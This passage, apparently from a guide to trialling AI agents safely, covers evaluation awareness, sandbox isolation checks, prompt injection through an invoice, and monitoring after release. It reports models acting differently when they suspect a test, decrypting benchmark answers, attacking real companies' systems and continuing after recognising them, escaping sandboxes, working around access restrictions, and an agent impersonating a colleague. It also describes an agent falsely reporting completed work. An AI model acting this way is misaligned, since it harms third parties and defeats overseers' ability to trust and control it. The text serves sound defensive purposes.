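To measure the effect, researchers have to change the model's belief about whether it is being tested and see whether its actions change too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lists several such studies, with conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning, and the rate of covert actions changed. Knecht and colleagues did much the same with open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers.

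Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in Opus 4.6. Some misbehaviour rose modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, while other tests showed little effect, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic says the increase may mean that the model behaves worse in real use than in tests, or that checking whether it is being tested is part of how it detects misuse in any setting.

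The largest recent effect comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). peralice used a task that offered an easy way to cheat and added one line to the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The drop suggests that Fable 5.2 had not fully recognised the test without the line, since otherwise the line would have made little difference.

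Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a web-search test and decrypted the answers. A company therefore can't assume that its agent behaves at its best during a trial and will behave only slightly worse in real use.

According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess one advanced model for misalignment because the model so often talked about being tested.

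### Why ordinary business tasks may be less affected

Most of this evidence comes from scenarios that tempt a model to cheat or cause harm. Marking invoice 4711 as paid offers no such temptation, so an agent has little reason to do it differently in a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model clearly suspected it was being tested mainly in extreme or test-like scenarios.

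Models also seem to voice less suspicion of being tested when information reaches them through tools, as most of an agent's information does. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) gave 15 models cues about a preference, either in the user's message or through a tool. A judge flagged test awareness in an average of 2.7% of cases when the cue was in the user's message and 0.9% when it came through a tool. As the previous section described, GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in simulated reruns of its coding tasks as it had in real use.

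None of these studies tested agents on invoices or customer accounts, though, and models that rarely say they suspect a test may still recognise one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates of stated suspicion in its own tests but considers it likely that models sometimes knew they were being tested and didn't mention it.

The business tasks most at risk are probably long, tedious ones with a shortcut. If the company with 40,000 dormant accounts asks its agent to check each one for stored files, the agent could check a few hundred and report that it had checked them all. An agent that suspects it is being tested might do the whole job in the trial and take the shortcut later. The company should compare the agent's report with the log of files the agent opened, both in the trial and afterwards.

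It can also repeat peralice's experiment on its own tasks, running each in a sandbox with and without a line announcing a test. A large difference means that the trial's results depend on whether the agent believes it is being tested. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that they don't, because the agent may have recognised the test even without the line.

Realistic data and ordinary names for servers and customers give the agent fewer clues that it is in a trial. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi reports that Anthropic relied on trial use of Opus 4.8 by its own staff and on sandboxes that it believed the model could not tell from real use. That belief is hard to check, since the model may react to clues that people overlook. A canary release avoids most of the problem because its customers are real, as long as the agent's prompt does not contain the word "canary".

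### Real systems mistaken for a test

An agent that wrongly believes it is in a test can do more damage than one that correctly recognises a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and found six in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

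In the tests, a model had to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt described this as a simulation without internet access, but the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company whose test environment Anthropic was using. When Claude came across real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise.

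Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that the targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
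- **Claude Mythos 5** published a harmful package in a public software registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the machines was 2026, and never reconsidered.
- **An internal research model** broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

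Anthropic warns against taking this as proof that newer models behave better, because the three models faced different situations. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the prompt was false. That fairly describes how each incident began, but Opus 4.7 continued after it had worked out the truth.

Many companies tell an agent that it is working in a sandbox, which gives it a reason to treat every record it can reach as disposable. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data gave a similar reason, saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging.

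A safer prompt lists the systems the agent may change and tells it to stop and ask if it reaches any others. Anthropic thinks a clear statement like this would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The wording can be the same in the trial and in live work, so it doesn't reveal a test or imply that mistakes are harmless. In its published principles, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to behave as if "the consequences may be real" even when it suspects a test. But an agent may ignore the prompt, so the sandbox itself has to block access to systems that aren't on the list.

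### Checking that the sandbox is sealed

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Anyone planning a trial should verify the isolation before the agent starts rather than rely on a settings page or a supplier's description.

Anthropic's incidents show how long an unverified assumption can last. The earliest happened in April, and nobody noticed until the review in July. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed either. Anthropic concluded that checking every path to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

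A tester can carry out most of the checks from inside the sandbox, using the same account and connections as the agent:

| Possible opening | Check before the trial | Result if the sandbox is sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Request a page from an outside server that the company owns | The request fails, and the server's log shows no visit |
| Live database | Add a marked record to the copy, then look for it through the agent's connection | The record is there, so the connection leads to the copy |
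| Leftover passwords | Search the files and settings for login details, and try any that turn up on a harmless live page | The live system refuses them |
| Email | Send a message to one of the company's own outside addresses | The message stays in the outbox |
| Permitted downloads | Ask the download service for an address that isn't on its list | The service refuses |

The tester should repeat these checks before each trial, because a change to the network can reopen a route that was closed last week. It also helps if the tester isn't the person who built the sandbox. Anthropic and Irregular had the same wrong belief about the connection, so asking each other about the settings might not have exposed the mistake.

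These checks cover only the routes the tester thought of, and a capable agent may look for others. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested recent models in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so an agent should have less reason to escape during an ordinary task. But 3.1% is still more than 50 scenarios. Mythos 5.2 also suspects more often than its predecessors did that it is being tested, so its lower rate may not carry over to real use.

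The company should therefore also put a barrier outside the sandbox, where the agent can't change it, and have it stop the run at the first unexpected connection. This limits the damage from an opening the checks missed, but only if the connection passes through the barrier.

### Inputs that the trial lacked

Even a sealed, realistic sandbox contains only what existed when somebody built it. Suppose an agent reads emails from suppliers and prepares payments. At 10 a.m. it works on a copy of the inbox with 12 emails and prepares 12 correct payments. A manager checks them and approves. At 2 p.m. the company runs the agent on the live inbox.

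A thirteenth email arrives at one o'clock with an invoice attached. The invoice's small print contains an instruction for "the system processing this document" to replace the supplier's account number on all open payments. The agent follows it and sends 12 payments to a fraudster. The morning's trial was accurate for the input the agent had then, which did not include this email.

In this kind of attack, which security researchers call prompt injection, the agent mistakes text in a document or web page for an instruction. Models are getting better at resisting it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. A company can add hostile documents to its trial data, but it can only include attacks it knows about, while a fraudster can keep rewriting an email until it works.

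An agent's memory also makes live work different from the trial. A new agent starts with no notes, but after three months it may have hundreds, some of them wrong. Wang and colleagues describe how a false statement can stay in memory, pass to another agent and lead to a change in an outside system. Running the trial with a copy of the live notes helps, but the copy can't include notes the agent hasn't written yet.

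In a live system, other agents can make changes that never occur in a single-agent trial. In one run that Wang and colleagues discuss, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of finding him in the company chat, then sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. It never changed the name back. A second agent looking for Alex Turner could then have written to the wrong account without making any mistake of its own. Testing several agents together would reveal some of these problems, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

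### Committing the result or running the agent again

The company with the 12 payments could have avoided the fraud by sending the payments the manager had checked instead of running the agent again. The thirteenth email would then have waited for the next trial. Approving either option can look the same on a manager's screen, but a new run may do things the manager has not checked.

A rerun can go wrong even if nothing has changed, because an agent may act differently on the same input. Suppose an agent gets a task right on 95% of attempts and fails at random on the rest. A reviewer rejects every wrong trial, and the company reruns the task after each approval. The live result will still be wrong 5% of the time, the same rate as without a trial. If the agent always fails on certain tasks, the trial helps, because the reviewer stops those tasks before the rerun. Committing the inspected result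 instead of rerunning the task removes both kinds of error, except those the reviewer misses. It also matters much less for that action whether the agent recognised the test, since a checked payment, for example, is the same payment whatever the agent believed while preparing it.

The live data may have changed since the trial, so committing the trial's result still requires the version and approval checks described earlier. If the hostile email was already in the copy, the result includes its effect, and the reviewer has to spot it. Some results can't be committed. A booking number from a simulated hotel isn't valid at the real one, so the agent or another program has to make the booking live. The company can at least set the hotel, the dates and the highest price in advance and have a program reject any request outside those limits.

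Restarting an agent after a failed trial does not reliably fix the problem either. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. They also note that under current frameworks a restored agent can repeat actions it has already committed, including payments.

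### Observation after release

Committing a checked result protects only that action. A new version of an agent will carry out thousands of tasks that nobody has inspected, so the company has to keep monitoring it after the trial ends.

A company can review a random sample of live tasks each week in the same way it reviewed the trial tasks. Suppose the agent skipped a required check in 2 of 200 trial tasks and skips it in 12 of 200 similar live tasks. If its behaviour were the same in both settings, a difference at least that large would appear only about 1% of the time. The company should then stop relying on the trial's results and look for the cause. The agent might have recognised that the trial was a test, or its behaviour might have changed because of a new kind of input or its own notes.

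Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact from the cases it has found so far.

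Reviewing an agent's logs can't prevent its first harmful action, and reviewers can find only what the logs record. A small weekly sample can also miss rare mistakes. The company should keep checking every payment and other irreversible action before it takes effect, even after a long period without problems.
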